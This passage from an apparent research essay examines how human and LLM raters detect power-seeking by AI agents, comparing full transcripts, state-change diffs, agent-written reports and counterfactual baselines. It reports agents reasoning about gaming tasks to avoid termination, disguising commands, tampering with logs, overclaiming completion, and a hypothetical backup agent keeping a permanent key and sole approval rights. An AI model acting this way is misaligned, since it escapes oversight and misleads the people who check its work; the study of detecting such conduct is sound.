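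*SysAdmin* mixes these questions. Azarm and colleagues say that their judges flagged actions beyond the task whether or not the agent's thoughts revealed an intention, but also that the thoughts let the judges distinguish a technical misunderstanding from deliberate power-seeking. In one run, Gemini 2.5 Pro repaired broken scripts and then wrote a report it hadn't been asked for on the most visited pages in a log file. The judge described the behaviour as largely compliant and gave it the maximum score for environment modification.

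Seeing an agent's reasoning can also make its behaviour look worse. In one run with the termination threat, Claude Opus 4.6 had a pass rate of 69% and, in its recorded thoughts, proposed fixing some failed tasks to get above 70%. The judge gave this 0.5 for self-preservation but noted that the agent did not act on the idea. In another run, the agent went back to work on an earlier task, and the judge gave it 0.8. Without the recorded thoughts, the judge would have had nothing to score in the first run and would probably have seen the second as thoroughness.

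In *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms*, Jones, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reworded harmless instructions until computer-using agents did something unsafe. They looked for actions the agent had deliberately planned, to exclude accidents such as clicking "delete" instead of "save". In one case, an agent that had to create a restricted account turned on password logins for the entire machine. Its reasoning showed that it had misread this as part of the task, so the change was deliberate even though the agent meant no harm. The raters were unanimous in 99% of cases on whether an agent had planned the harmful action.

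But that only shows people agree about what the agent wrote. Jones and colleagues call stated reasoning an "imperfect proxy", partly because a model could disguise its plans. Some agents also provide no reasoning. OpenAI's Operator didn't, so Jones and colleagues needed a more capable model to summarise its runs reliably from actions and screenshots alone.

Sun and colleagues best measured the effect of removing an agent's reasoning, although they studied LLM judges of task success. Without the agent's thoughts, the judges' accuracy fell by 1.8 percentage points on average and 11.6% of their verdicts changed. This share is not far above the 6% to 9% of verdicts that change when the same judge evaluates the same run twice with some randomness in its output. Removing the text of the actions as well lowered accuracy by 7.2 points and changed 22.7% of verdicts.

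So the thoughts helped slightly on average. Yet the judges' most common mistake was to accept an unfinished task as complete, and they marked failed runs as successful three times as often as they marked successful runs as failed. Sun and colleagues attribute this to the judges' reliance on the agent's own account, which often ended with a confident claim of success. Most accounts may be honest enough to help judges on average, but the false ones that mislead them matter most for power labels.

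Suppose that at step 31 of the backup run, the agent reasons that a permanent key will prevent interruptions during the transfer. A rater who reads this may find it sensible and decide that the key was necessary. A rater who sees only the action would have to ask how long the transfer needed, and would find that a 24-hour key was enough. Anthropic's tests are consistent with this concern, since its automatic judge did worse on overstepping when it saw the agent's messages.

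I think it is better to hide the agent's reasoning while raters judge whether its actions gained power, then reveal the reasoning and ask why the agent acted. If raters also reconsider their first answer after seeing the reasoning, and the interface keeps both answers, the team can count how many labels changed. This takes extra time, but the rater has already read the run.

### What careful reading costs

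Sun and colleagues had three people label each of 1,128 runs as a whole, some of them 100 steps long. The raters read every screenshot, thought and action, and had to write down their reasons. All three agreed on 75% of runs, and two senior reviewers settled the other 282 by discussion. Discarding 109 runs for poor quality left 1,019. The process, including a second review of the hardest cases, took about 800 hours of human time, or 43 minutes for each of the 1,128 runs.

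At that rate, labelling all 2,800 *SysAdmin* tasks would take about 2,000 hours, or roughly a year of full-time work for one person. These tasks are shorter, with at most 25 turns each, so the work might take much less time. It would still take far longer than checking 102 tasks, which helps explain why Azarm and colleagues relied on an assumption for the rest.

The raters labelled carefully, but when the senior reviewers re-examined 373 difficult runs, they found 18 with a label that was simply wrong. The raters made these errors even though they were judging success and had a stated goal to compare with the result.

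LLM judges are much cheaper, but they seem weakest on the question closest to power, which is whether a successful agent kept to what the user wanted. The best judge in *OSReward* matched the human verdict on success in 89.7% of runs. The highest score among the strong judges on keeping to what the user wanted was only 58.7%, and giving every run the same mark would earn 50%. Human raters found stray actions in 59 of 439 successful runs, but the judges tended to give top marks to those runs too.

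People also disagree more when they have to decide what counts as harmful. Jones and colleagues had three researchers review 166 runs that an automatic evaluator had flagged as unsafe. The researchers saw the complete run with the agent's reasoning and screenshots, a machine-written summary, and the evaluator's verdict and explanation. They answered four questions in order, and a "no" ended the review:

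1. Did the flagged action happen?
2. Was it really harmful?
3. Was the instruction harmless and realistic, without asking for the harm?
4. Did the agent plan the harmful action?

The researchers confirmed 79.5% of the flags by majority vote. Jones and colleagues call this share of correct flags the true positive rate, though that term usually means the share of real harms detected. The researchers were unanimous on 70.5% of the runs, so pairs of them agreed about 80% of the time. Because most answers were "yes", they would have agreed about 64% of the time by chance. Fleiss' kappa, which extends Cohen's kappa to more than two raters, was 0.453.

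The reviewers unanimously agreed about what had happened in 94.6% of cases, but they were unanimous about whether the action was harmful in only 81.2%. They also overturned 31% of the flags that the evaluator had rated low in severity, compared with 9% of those it had rated high. Power labels would probably follow this pattern, with raters agreeing that the agent became sole approver at step 44 but disagreeing about whether that was excessive.

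The evaluator's verdict on the screen may have influenced the reviewers, so 79.5% could be too high. It may also have influenced their check of 50 runs that the evaluator had passed, in which they found one miss, an unnecessary change to a text editor's autosave setting. Hiding the verdict until the reviewer has answered would avoid this problem.

Raters can agree much more when they judge single actions. In *When Actions Go Off-Task* (2026), three annotators labelled 2,264 actions as either consistent with the user's task or off-task in one of three ways, with a kappa of 0.84. The comparison is rough, because the questions differed and another annotator had already removed uninformative steps, such as clicks on empty space. Higher agreement also doesn't mean that raters are more accurate when they see less, since three raters who see only step 31 may all choose the same wrong label.

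Designers can make whole runs quicker to read without removing anything from them. The two interfaces in the *AgentGUI* study arranged the same kinds of information differently. Each participant read one run in each interface and answered 14 or 15 questions about each run. Half of them started with the new interface. Participants were more accurate with the new interface and also faster, taking 90 seconds per question instead of 145. The score with the old interface was 50%, which accounts for part of the difference in accuracy.

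With the new interface, users saved the most time on questions about files the agent had produced, which took 74 seconds less, and about how it had spent its time, which took 59 seconds less. The new interface had a separate tab for files and a chart for time, whereas users of the old one had to work out the timing from message timestamps. An interface for judging power could similarly gather all changes to accounts and permissions in one place. But raters can't learn what the task required from the layout, however good it is. Even with the new interface, users took about 22 minutes to answer a full set of questions about runs that had taken the agents 19 to 40 minutes.

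### When nobody can read the whole record

Reading everything becomes impossible when many agents work at once. In July 2026, for example, agents from an OpenAI test attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, describes an attempt to understand the attack. About 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. The investigators also received around 1,300 extremely long transcripts of individual runs, which included the agents' reasoning.

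Two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. Reading the messages alone would have taken 194 hours at ten seconds each, but three people working eight hours a day for six days have only 144 hours. They therefore left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as "often-unreliable", and used about $400,000 worth of computing credits provided by OpenAI.

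The AI agents sorted the messages into categories, but they were especially bad at distinguishing attempts to trick the test's automatic scorer from attempts to tamper with logs. METR merged the two categories in its analysis. A study of power would need to distinguish them, because tampering with logs evades oversight, while tricking a scorer may only be cheating on a test.

For some questions, the investigators took samples. To estimate how many agents had received work that traced back to one coordinating agent, they examined 30 randomly chosen runs and found 9 that had. With a sample of that size, the true share could be anywhere from about 15% to 49%. That is enough to show that the coordinator mattered, but a sample of 30 would probably miss something that happened in one run out of a hundred.

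People also misread the record. The investigators first thought a recurring word in the messages referred to a phase of a project. On their third visit, they learned it was an agent's name. A rater who sees one excerpt is unlikely to notice such a mistake, because either reading may make sense there.

The record also left out a small fraction of the relevant activity, and in roughly 7% of the transcripts that METR evaluated, agents had made some commands look like different ones. These falsifications were small, but a rater normally can't detect them from the transcript and needs a second source, such as the logs of the server that received the commands.

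When several agents work together, even a complete and accurate transcript of one agent's run may not show a rater enough. Suppose the company had split the backup job among three agents that could message one another. One gets access to the payroll, another makes the permanent key, and the third becomes sole approver. Three raters could each read one full trajectory and correctly conclude that their agent could not keep reading the payroll on its own. Someone would have to read all three runs and the messages between them to see what the agents could do together.

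## Summaries of what the agent did and of what changed

When the full record of a run is too long for anyone to read, raters can be shown a summary that fits on one screen. A process summary is a shortened account of what the agent did, such as "created a service account, bought storage credit and copied the files". It condenses the record, so it can't include anything the record left out. A state-change summary lists the differences between the world before the run and after it. Because it comes from inspecting the world both times, it can reveal an effect that the agent never mentioned, but not how the agent caused it.

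### Comparing two snapshots

To make a state-change summary of the backup run, a team would work through six stages.

1. Record the state before the run, meaning every account, permission, key, credit balance and approval rule. This has to cover the new provider as well as the company, because the storage credit exists only in the provider's billing system.
2. Record the same things again after the run.
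3. Take the difference between the two records.
4. Filter out changes that have no bearing on power, such as the copied backup files.
5. Attribute each remaining change to whoever made it, using the logs in which many systems note the account behind a change.
6. Present the result, with the old and new values side by side.

*Agent-Diff* (Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson, 2026) automates the comparison to test agents on office tasks in copies of services such as Slack and Google Calendar. It stores each service as tables in which every row has an identifier. A row was added if its identifier appears only in the second snapshot, deleted if it appears only in the first, and changed if it appears in both with different contents. For the backup run, the same method would give a list like this one.

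| What changed | Before | After | Made by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service account | None | Active | Agent |
| Read access to payroll | No | Yes | Agent |
| Storage credit | $0 | $4,400 unspent | Agent |
| Access key to the backups | None | One, with no expiry date | Agent |
| Approver of backup changes | Company staff | Agent only | Agent |
| Users on the system | – | Two more | Colleague |

The rater now reads six lines instead of 60 steps. The payroll access, the permanent key and the approval rights appear close together, so the rater doesn't have to remember one while reading about the others. The rater still has to work out what the agent could do with all three.

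Pysklo and colleagues also list in advance the changes each task should produce and the fields to ignore, such as the time of the last update. Any other change counts as a side effect, and the agent fails the task. This rule is close to a test for excess. If a team listed the service account, access to the old backups and $400 of storage as expected, most of the changes in the table would remain unexplained.

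But the rule depends on how precise the list is. A permanent access key will pass if the list allows one new key without specifying an expiry date, or if the team ignores all dates because they change so often. Pysklo and colleagues could prepare a list for each of their 224 tasks because they had designed the tasks, using language models to draft them and people to review them. A company that gives its agent a different job every day would have to write a new list each time.

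It is also easy to tell which changes the agent made in *Agent-Diff*, because each agent works alone in its own copy of the services. In a real company, other people are working at the same time. Without the last column of the table, a rater might think the agent had created the colleague's two users as spare logins.

Dropping every change that someone else made would also remove real gains. If the administrator had personally entered the new approval rule at step 44, the logs would list the change under the administrator's name. The team would then drop it, and the rater would never learn that the agent had become sole approver. It is safer to label each change with its author and drop only those that don't affect the agent's abilities, such as the two users. The comparison would still include gains that would have happened anyway, because its baseline is the state before the run.

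### What two snapshots miss

The temporary account existed only during the run, so it appears in neither snapshot. Raters who must decide whether the agent ever held more power than it needed therefore don't see this evidence.

More frequent snapshots would help. *AgentStepper* (Hutter and Pradel, 2026) describes a debugging tool for coding agents that saves the state of the code after every action and shows what changed. A similar tool for accounts and permissions would show the temporary account as one addition and one deletion. But with a snapshot after every step, the list of changes could become nearly as long as the record it summarizes.

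Snapshots also miss what the agent read. The table shows that the backup agent could open the payroll, but not whether it did. When the agent in Song and colleagues' test read the shop's hidden password, nothing on the site changed, so a state-change summary made at that moment would have been empty even though the agent had gained access.

The final state also doesn't show whether the administrator consented to the change at step 44, because it is the same whether they understood the change, misunderstood it or never heard of it. How often this matters depends on how often agents reach a good result improperly, which *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) calls "corrupt success".

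*BABA-Bench* (2026) tested agents that act on behalf of patients. The agents achieved every required outcome in 921 of 1,974 runs, but in 254 of those 921 they broke at least one procedural rule. The share of successful runs with a violation rose from 11% in the easiest settings to 45% in the hardest. Across all runs, 82% of the incidents involving permission concerned the patient's consent, and the largest group was exchanges of patient information without that consent. The benchmark recorded rule violations rather than gains in power, but a rater who saw only the outcomes could not have found those violations.

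The corresponding figure in *Willful Disobedience* (2026) is higher but less relevant to power. Of 58 customer-service runs in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet got a perfect outcome score, 48 contained a violation. One common violation was writing to the user and issuing a command in the same message, which broke the system's protocol but gave the agent no extra control.

Some benchmarks add other evidence for this reason. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) compares the final database with a correct version in each of 507 business cases, which catches extra effects such as duplicate records. It also checks requirements that can't be verified from the database alone.

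Even the recorded state may be incomplete. *VeriEvolve* (2026) lists the gaps in its snapshots of several kinds of software. Its database snapshots don't fully represent some types of object or some large tables, and some of its browser tasks have no observable result to record. If an agent gains a permission that falls in one of these gaps, the summary won't show it.

### Three studies of people checking an agent's work

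Process summaries keep some of the order and explanation that snapshots lose. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* tested whether people can use them to find problems, in three studies of 12 people each. All the participants worked for a large technology firm and had some experience with agents. They judged whether an agent had got the right answer or completed its task, not whether its actions gained power.

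The first study used Magentic-UI, an interface that shows a web-browsing agent's plan, its individual actions, short summaries of groups of actions, and screenshots. Participants ran three tasks at once and could step in to correct the agent. Excluding attempts that ran out of time or hit technical errors, the result was wrong in one of nine attempts to order a pizza, five of ten attempts to collect recipes, and ten of twelve attempts to compare the cost of annual aquarium passes with daily tickets.

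The mistakes were small but changed the result. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent couldn't find the child's price and made up an estimate. Only three participants noticed, and none of them got the right answer. In the failed pizza order, the participant believed the agent's log, which listed three items as added to the cart, but the cart contained only two. A state-change summary of the cart would have exposed this error.

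The second study tried three shorter displays of finished runs:

- a flowchart of the agent's main actions;
- a short written account with citations, in which underlined phrases opened the relevant screenshots;
- a list of what the task required, with a mark against each requirement that the agent had met, followed by the assumptions the agent had made.

| Display | Wrong answers caught | Average time on wrong answers |
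|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 427 seconds |
| Account with citations | 52% | 294 seconds |
| Requirements and assumptions | 65% | 542 seconds |

Each percentage rests on 23 judgements, so participants caught 9, 12 and 15 errors with the three displays. Each display was also used for different tasks, which were not balanced across displays, so the list of requirements may have had the easier errors. The participants' explanations give a better reason to distrust the flowchart. When they accepted a wrong answer, they often wrote that the agent's process had seemed reasonable, and a flowchart makes the process easy to follow but leaves out the details where a step went wrong. But participants also complained that the list of requirements took events out of context, and they went back to the full record more often when they used it.

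For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues combined these ideas in a new interface that linked each requirement and assumption to the relevant lines of the record and the screenshots. A green tick meant that the agent had met the requirement, a yellow question mark meant that this was unclear, and a red cross meant that the evidence contradicted it. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with this interface and four with the standard one, and half of the answers in each set were wrong.

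Accuracy was 77% with the new interface (37 of 48 judgements correct) and 73% with the standard one (35 of 48). Going by the published averages, the two extra correct judgements were both on right answers, which participants accepted 24 times out of 24 with the new interface and 22 times out of 24 with the standard one. They caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either interface, so the new one did not reduce misses.

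The study reports its effects as Hedges' g, which expresses a difference between two averages in units of the typical spread of the data:

g = J × (average with new interface − average with standard interface) / s

Here, s is the pooled standard deviation, and J is a factor slightly below 1 that corrects for small samples. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. For example, participants who correctly caught an error took an average of 230 seconds with the new interface and 271 with the standard one. The difference of −41 seconds, divided by a standard deviation of about 62 and multiplied by 0.97, gives −0.65.

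| Effect of the new interface | g | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
| Time taken to catch an error correctly | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
| Confidence when wrongly accepting an answer | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |

The interval for time includes zero, so the gain in speed could be chance. The interval for confidence barely excludes zero. Average confidence in wrongly accepted answers rose from 3.6 to 4.8 on a seven-point scale, based on 11 such answers with each interface. These results are suggestive at best, but the apparent rise in confidence is worrying because a rater who is confident in a wrong label is less likely to ask for a second opinion.

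The ticks may have contributed to this. The researchers prepared them by hand and deliberately matched them to the agent's record, so a requirement that the record falsely showed as met got a green tick. A display of the agent's power could easily have the same problem. If the agent claims at step 57 to have removed all temporary access, and the summary turns that claim into a tick beside "no leftover access", the rater has a reason to stop looking before reaching the permanent key.

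A list of requirements might still help people more in judging power than it did in judging answers, since raters have to know what the task required before they can judge whether the agent gained more power than it needed. They also have fewer ways to check. Participants in the third study could do the task themselves in a browser, but a rater can't move a company's backups again to find out whether the agent needed access to the payroll.

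### When the agent writes the summary

In everyday use, the agent usually writes the summary, as a final message about what it has done. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compares such messages with session logs, using data from 5,851 real coding sessions that contained 355,942 actions. The main comparison covers the 5,115 sessions that had both a final message and a log.

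The median session had 59 actions, and the median report made four claims. On average, a report referred to only 9.4% of the actions. Many of the omitted actions may have been unimportant. But at that rate, a report on the 60-step backup run would refer to five or six steps, so it would leave out at least one of the seven that matter, however well the agent chose what to include.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also gave the reports to a language model and asked it to reconstruct the kinds of actions in the session, such as reading files or running commands. The reconstructions scored 0.20 on average, where 1 would mean the right number of actions of every kind. Reports left out only 1.6 percentage points more when sessions went badly, meaning that the developer later changed or removed the agent's code, than when they went well.

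Reports also tended to resemble the agent's plan when the agent had departed from it. To measure this, the study took the share of a report's actions that appeared in the same order in the plan and subtracted the share that appeared in the same order in the log. If a report implies four actions, and three fit the plan but only two fit the log, the result is 3/4 − 2/4 = 0.25. A positive number means the report is closer to the plan than to what happened.

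The median was zero, so reports were not generally closer to the plan than to the work. But the number tended to be higher when the agent departed further from its plan (rank correlation 0.55), and controlling for the lengths of the plan, log and report barely changed this relationship. In the sessions with the largest departures, reports were typically closer to the abandoned plan than to the work.

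This measure is coarse, because it sorts all actions into six types and most reports make only a few claims. It couldn't detect an agent that planned to create a 24-hour key, created a permanent one and then reported creating a 24-hour key, since creating either key counts as the same type of action. It also doesn't show that agents intend to mislead anyone. A model that has learned to write coherent reports could produce the same pattern.

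Other studies checked whether the claims in agents' reports were true, and found that most errors made the agent's work look better than it was. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026), 69.3% of the unfaithful claims overstated the success of the task. One agent received a request about a branch, a separate line of development, in a contributor's own copy of a project. It created a branch in the main project instead and reported "Done". *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) gave agents sets of files to review, and in 67.9% of runs they left at least one required file completely unread. Depending on the model, between 59% and 96% of the reports on incomplete runs either claimed a full review or didn't mention that the review was incomplete.

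Agents' admissions of failure seem more reliable than their claims of completion. In *AgentSWE* (2026), the evidence contradicted nine reports, and in all nine the agent had claimed completion. It contradicted none of the 21 reports in which the agent admitted partial completion or failure. With only 21 cases, the true rate of false admissions could be as high as 13%. Even so, a rater has better reason to believe an agent that reports keeping an unnecessary key than one that reports keeping nothing.

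Using these reports for power labels is a problem because the agent being judged selects the evidence. It can mislead raters without lying. "I created a service account, moved all the backups and verified the copies" is true of the backup run, and a rater who read it would probably choose the label "harmless".

The omissions in a short summary are harder to correct for when the agent chooses what to include. If six of the 60 steps were chosen at random, the permanent key would appear in one summary out of ten. The payroll access, the key and the approval rights would all appear together in only about one in 1,700. That is very bad, but the team can calculate it, and could then draw more steps or estimate how many gains its raters were missing. If the agent chooses the six steps, the team can't calculate these chances, because they depend on why the agent mentions some things and not others.

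### A separate model or fixed code

A team can avoid this conflict by having something other than the agent write the summary. A separate model would not be summarizing its own actions, and it can read the whole record and pick out what is relevant to power. But it may still treat the agent's account of events as true.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used a language model to decide whether the logs supported claims in the agents' reports, and compared its verdicts with hand labels on 99 claims. The model accepted 37 of the 63 claims that the human reader found unsupported, and rejected only seven of the 36 that the reader found supported. Agreement was poor, with a kappa of 0.185, so the researchers drew no conclusions from the model's verdicts. The model came from the same family as most of the agents, which may have made it more lenient. A summariser with the same weakness would report the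 agent's false claims as fact.

Fixed code doesn't rely on the agent's account. It can read the list of permissions at the end of the run and report that a key still works, whatever the agent wrote. It also gives the same result each time. But it can find only the kinds of change that somebody programmed it to look for, and it can't tell that a permission was unnecessary without a list of what the task required. It works best for detecting changes in keys and balances, and worst for detecting influence over people.

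Hutter and Pradel combine the two in *AgentStepper*. Fixed code records each change to the software, and a separate model writes a short description of it. Readers who doubt the description can click through to the change itself. The tool also condenses every message between the agent and its tools into one sentence. The model that does this has instructions to leave out repetitive material and highlight what differs from the previous message. This makes the summaries easier to scan, but it could hide evidence that the agent is gaining power. If "expires: never" appears in message after message, the model may treat it as repetition and omit it.

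Twelve people took part in the test, some using *AgentStepper* and others using raw logs with whatever software they liked. Those with *AgentStepper* found the bug in an agent's program in 60% of cases, compared with 17% for the others. The two groups scored almost the same on questions about what an agent had done, at 67% and 64%. The study doesn't isolate the effect of the summaries from that of the list of code changes and the tool's other features, and it doesn't compare the summaries with ones written by the agent. I would still use code to list what changed and a model only to explain it, because a rater can then check the explanation against a list that neither the agent nor the model wrote.

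### Raters who have seen a suggested answer

A summary from a neutral source can still influence the label if it suggests what the label should be. People tend to stay close to the first plausible answer they see, which psychologists call anchoring. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, tested this with 410 annotators, who labelled the themes in excerpts from community conversations. Some worked without help, while others saw labels from a language model, either as a list below the text or already highlighted among the possible answers.

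Without seeing GPT-4's suggestions, the majority of annotators chose 40% of the labels it would have suggested. With the suggestions on the screen, they chose between 81% and 87%. This happened even when they were told that the suggestions came from an AI system. All five annotators of an excerpt agreed fully with the suggestions 8% of the time when they hadn't seen them and 38% of the time when the interface had already highlighted them. The suggestions made annotators more confident but not faster.

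These results show that checking a model against people who have seen its answers is a poor test. They don't show that the labels got worse, because choosing themes is subjective. GPT-4's score (F1, where 1 is perfect) rose from 0.47 against independent human labels to 0.79 against labels from people who had seen its suggestions. An LLM judge of power would look better in the same way if the people checking its verdicts could see them. The raters would also agree with each other more, without having better evidence.

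*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) could compare raters' judgments with correct answers. The raters checked whether sentences written by an AI system were factually accurate, some with help from a model that searched the web. The study focused on 280 sentences for which the model had low confidence and was right only about 60% of the time. Different groups of raters saw different parts of the model's work.

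| What raters saw | Accuracy when the model was right | Accuracy when the model was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdict | 86% | Significantly worse than with no help |

Quoted evidence helped when the model was right and did no measurable harm when it was wrong. The reasoning and verdict helped more when they were right but misled people when they were wrong, so overall accuracy didn't clearly improve. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) found a similar imbalance when people saw a model's two most likely answers. Accuracy rose by 17.4 points on questions the model had got right but didn't rise significantly on the others.

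This suggests showing raters who label power gains the payroll permission and the key's missing expiry date, without describing the run as low-risk. Most runs are harmless, so a suggested label of "harmless" will usually be right. Raters will then have little reason to question it and may miss the power gains they are supposed to find.

Such help can also become less useful as raters gain experience. When Jain and colleagues tested the same pool of raters again after more practice, unassisted accuracy on the full set had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. The quoted evidence no longer made a significant difference on the hard sentences, and the fullest version, with the verdict and a confidence score, now made raters less accurate than no help. A summary that helps new raters may therefore not help them six months later.

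One remedy for anchoring is to have raters give their own answer before they see the model's. Annotators did this in *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a study of how to label what speakers reveal about themselves. The model's answers were still useful because they sometimes included things the annotators had overlooked.

However, a team can't hold back a summary that is the rater's only evidence, and the summary's wording can suggest a label without stating one. Step 44 could be summarized as "the agent took on responsibility for approving backup changes", which sounds like help, or as "nobody can now change the backups without the agent", which sounds like a takeover. A line such as "approver: company staff before, agent only after" gives the writer less choice of wording.

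## Comparing what happened with what would have happened

A rater who reads "approver: company staff before, agent only after" learns what changed, but not whether it would have changed anyway or whether moving the backups required it. A counterfactual comparison adds this. It sets what happened beside what would have happened under a baseline, which is an alternative course of events, and the rater judges the difference:

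difference = agent's power after its own course − agent's power after the baseline

How much the agent gained depends on the baseline. Right after step 22 of the backup run, the agent holds $4,800 of storage credit. If it had done nothing, it would hold none, so its whole gain in credit is $4,800. If it had bought only what the move needed, it would hold $400, so its excess is $4,400.

### Four baselines

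Researchers developed several baselines while studying the related problem of how to stop an agent from causing side effects, such as breaking a vase on its way across a room. To penalise the agent for the damage, they had to decide what the room would otherwise have looked like. *Penalizing Side Effects Using Stepwise Relative Reachability* (Krakovna et al., 2018) compares three options: the starting state, the agent doing nothing throughout, and the agent doing nothing from each step on. Power labels need a fourth baseline, which is the least that the task required.

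Three of the four produce a single list at the end of the backup run.

| Difference at the end of the run | Against the starting state | Against doing nothing throughout | Against the least required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colleague's two users | Listed | Cancel out | Cancel out |
| Service account | Listed | Listed | Cancels out |
| Read access to payroll | Listed | Listed | Listed |
| Unspent credit | $4,400 | $4,400 | $4,400 |
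| Permanent key | Listed | Listed | Listed, because a 24-hour key would do |
| Sole approval of changes | Listed | Listed | Listed |

The starting state is the easiest baseline because the team only has to record it. It also fits the definition of a power gain as an increase between two points in time. But it attributes to the agent whatever other people did in the meantime, including the colleague's two users. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a conveyor belt that carries sushi to a customer. An agent that loses reward for any change from the starting state has a reason to take the sushi off the belt, because otherwise the customer will eat it.

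If the baseline is the agent doing nothing throughout, the two users come off the list, because the colleague would have added them anyway. The service account stays on the list, although the move required it. Almost any agent that completes a task will gain something by this standard, so raters who flag every positive difference will flag most successful runs. This baseline can also miss power that an agent keeps by failing to give it up. Suppose the company had lent the agent an administrator's password and told it to delete its copy when it finished. An idle agent would still have the password, so raters would see no difference if the agent did the job and kept the password.

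The third baseline compares each action with a pause at the same moment. At step 31, the service account exists in both versions, and only the permanent key differs. The temporary account counts as a gain at step 12 and a loss at step 57. Comparing step by step locates each change, but the backup run needs 60 comparisons instead of one, and the method can miss delayed effects. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent that drops a vase from a tall building. By the time the vase hits the ground, it would break even if the agent paused. Similarly, if the backup agent scheduled a job at step 20 to make itself an administrator at midnight, it would have no new rights in either version just after step 20 and the same new rights in both at midnight. To find the gain, someone has to run both versions forward from step 20 until after midnight.

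Researchers accept this extra work because comparing the agent's actions with doing nothing throughout creates a different problem for training. An agent might earn a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it falls from the end, and a penalty for any difference from a world in which it did nothing. It then has a reason to save the vase, collect the reward, and put the vase back on the belt to break, to avoid the penalty.

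### Measuring the difference

A baseline still leaves open how to measure the difference. Krakovna and colleagues count the situations that the agent could have reached under the baseline but now can't:

relative reachability penalty = (1/N) × Σ_s max(0, R(baseline, s) − R(actual, s))

Here, N is the number of possible situations, and R is how easily the agent can reach situation s, from 0 to 1. If the agent could have reached all four possible situations but can now reach only three, the penalty is 1/4. This formula counts lost options, so a power display would reverse the subtraction to count the situations the agent can reach now but could not have reached under the baseline.

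Attainable utility preservation, a method by Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2020), measures instead how an action changes the agent's ability to pursue a set of other goals:

penalty = Σ_i | Q_i(action) − Q_i(doing nothing) |

Q_i is how well the agent could expect to do at the i-th goal afterwards. Suppose the spare storage credit raises Q_i from 3 to 5 for one goal and leaves it at 2 for another. The penalty is then 2. The formula takes the absolute value, so it penalises losses of ability as much as gains. Deleting the temporary account could therefore be penalised as much as creating it. Someone labelling power gains would count only the increases.

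The baseline has to come from outside the agent's plans, so neither formula compares the agent's prospects with its own earlier expectations. If they did, an agent that had planned the whole run from the start would appear to gain nothing, because it would have expected to get the permanent key all along.

### The least that the task required

The natural baseline for labelling power-seeking, as *SysAdmin* defines it, is the minimum necessary for the task. In the backup run, this leaves only the excess. The display can also show how the excess relates to the whole gain:

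(actual − doing nothing) = (least required − doing nothing) + (actual − least required)

For the credit at step 22, the $4,800 splits into $400 that the move needed and $4,400 of excess. A rater who thinks the move needed $1,000 instead can see at once that the excess falls to $3,800.

However, someone has to decide what the task required, and there may be no single answer. With one-hour keys, the agent would hold less power than with a 24-hour key, but an administrator would have to renew them all day, so the longer key could count as either a requirement of the task or a convenience. Two courses of action can also need different kinds of power. If one needs brief control over approvals and the other needs lasting read access to old files, Tarsney's argument implies that it may be impossible to rank them without knowing the agent's goals.

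What the task required may also be clear only afterwards. Suppose the storage provider had estimated before the move that it would cost between $300 and $5,000. Buying $4,800 of credit would then have been cautious, even though $400 turned out to be enough. The spare credit is still excess at the end, but a label for power-seeking at step 22 should be based on what looked sufficient at that point, which raters can't tell from the final bill alone.

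Some teams will find it easier to compare an agent with normal practice, which is a different and more lenient baseline. The *SysAdmin* judge did this when it accepted administrator rights that were unneeded but routine.

### Running the task again from an earlier step

A team can observe the starting state but has to construct the other baselines. The most direct way is to return to an earlier point in the run and continue differently from there. *From Watching to Steering* (Yan, Lei and colleagues, 2026) describes VibeTrace, a tool that allows this for coding agents. A user picks any earlier action, writes a new instruction and starts a second branch, which keeps all the work up to that point. The interface draws both branches in one graph, so the user can see where they diverge and compare the results.

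In one case, a user asked an agent to build a web application that suggests meals, and the agent chose the colours and visual style without asking. The user went back to just before the agent began building and told it to settle the design first. On the new branch, the agent asked several design questions before building anything. A team could similarly fork the backup run just before step 31 and tell the agent to create a key that expires in 24 hours. If the move still succeeds, that is good evidence that the move didn't need a permanent key.

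If the move fails, the evidence is weaker, because the agent might have failed for another reason. Language models usually generate text partly at random, so two branches can differ even when nobody has changed anything. When Yan and colleagues ran an unmodified agent five times on the same 20 coding tasks, the amount of text it processed varied between runs with a standard deviation of about a third of the average. Suppose an agent creates permanent keys in 30% of runs, whatever its instructions. If the original run contains a key, a single fork with a new instruction will lack one 70% of the time, and the instruction will seem to have worked. Running ten forks with the instruction and ten without would probably show that it made no difference.

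The fork also has to restore the people and systems around the agent, which is harder than restoring the agent's files. A team can rewind a test copy of the billing system, but it can't make a real administrator forget that the agent has already asked for approval rights. To rerun step 44, the team would need another administrator or a model to play the role. Outside a test environment, the team might also have to buy the storage twice.

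Raters would then have to read two branches instead of one. Yan and colleagues found that their graph made single runs easier to read. Twenty people answered ten multiple-choice questions about coding runs, half with the graph and half with ordinary logs. With the graph, they got 95% right and took an average of 44 seconds per question. With the logs, they got 76% right and took 100 seconds. The questions asked what the agent had done and where it had gone wrong, so the results don't show that people can judge a difference in power between two branches.

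### Predicting what the same agent would have done

A team that can't rerun events can ask a model to predict what would have happened. One difficult task is predicting what the same agent would have done in different circumstances, given what it did in the actual ones. For example, the model might have to predict whether the backup agent would still have found a way to keep its access if the provider had offered only 24-hour keys.

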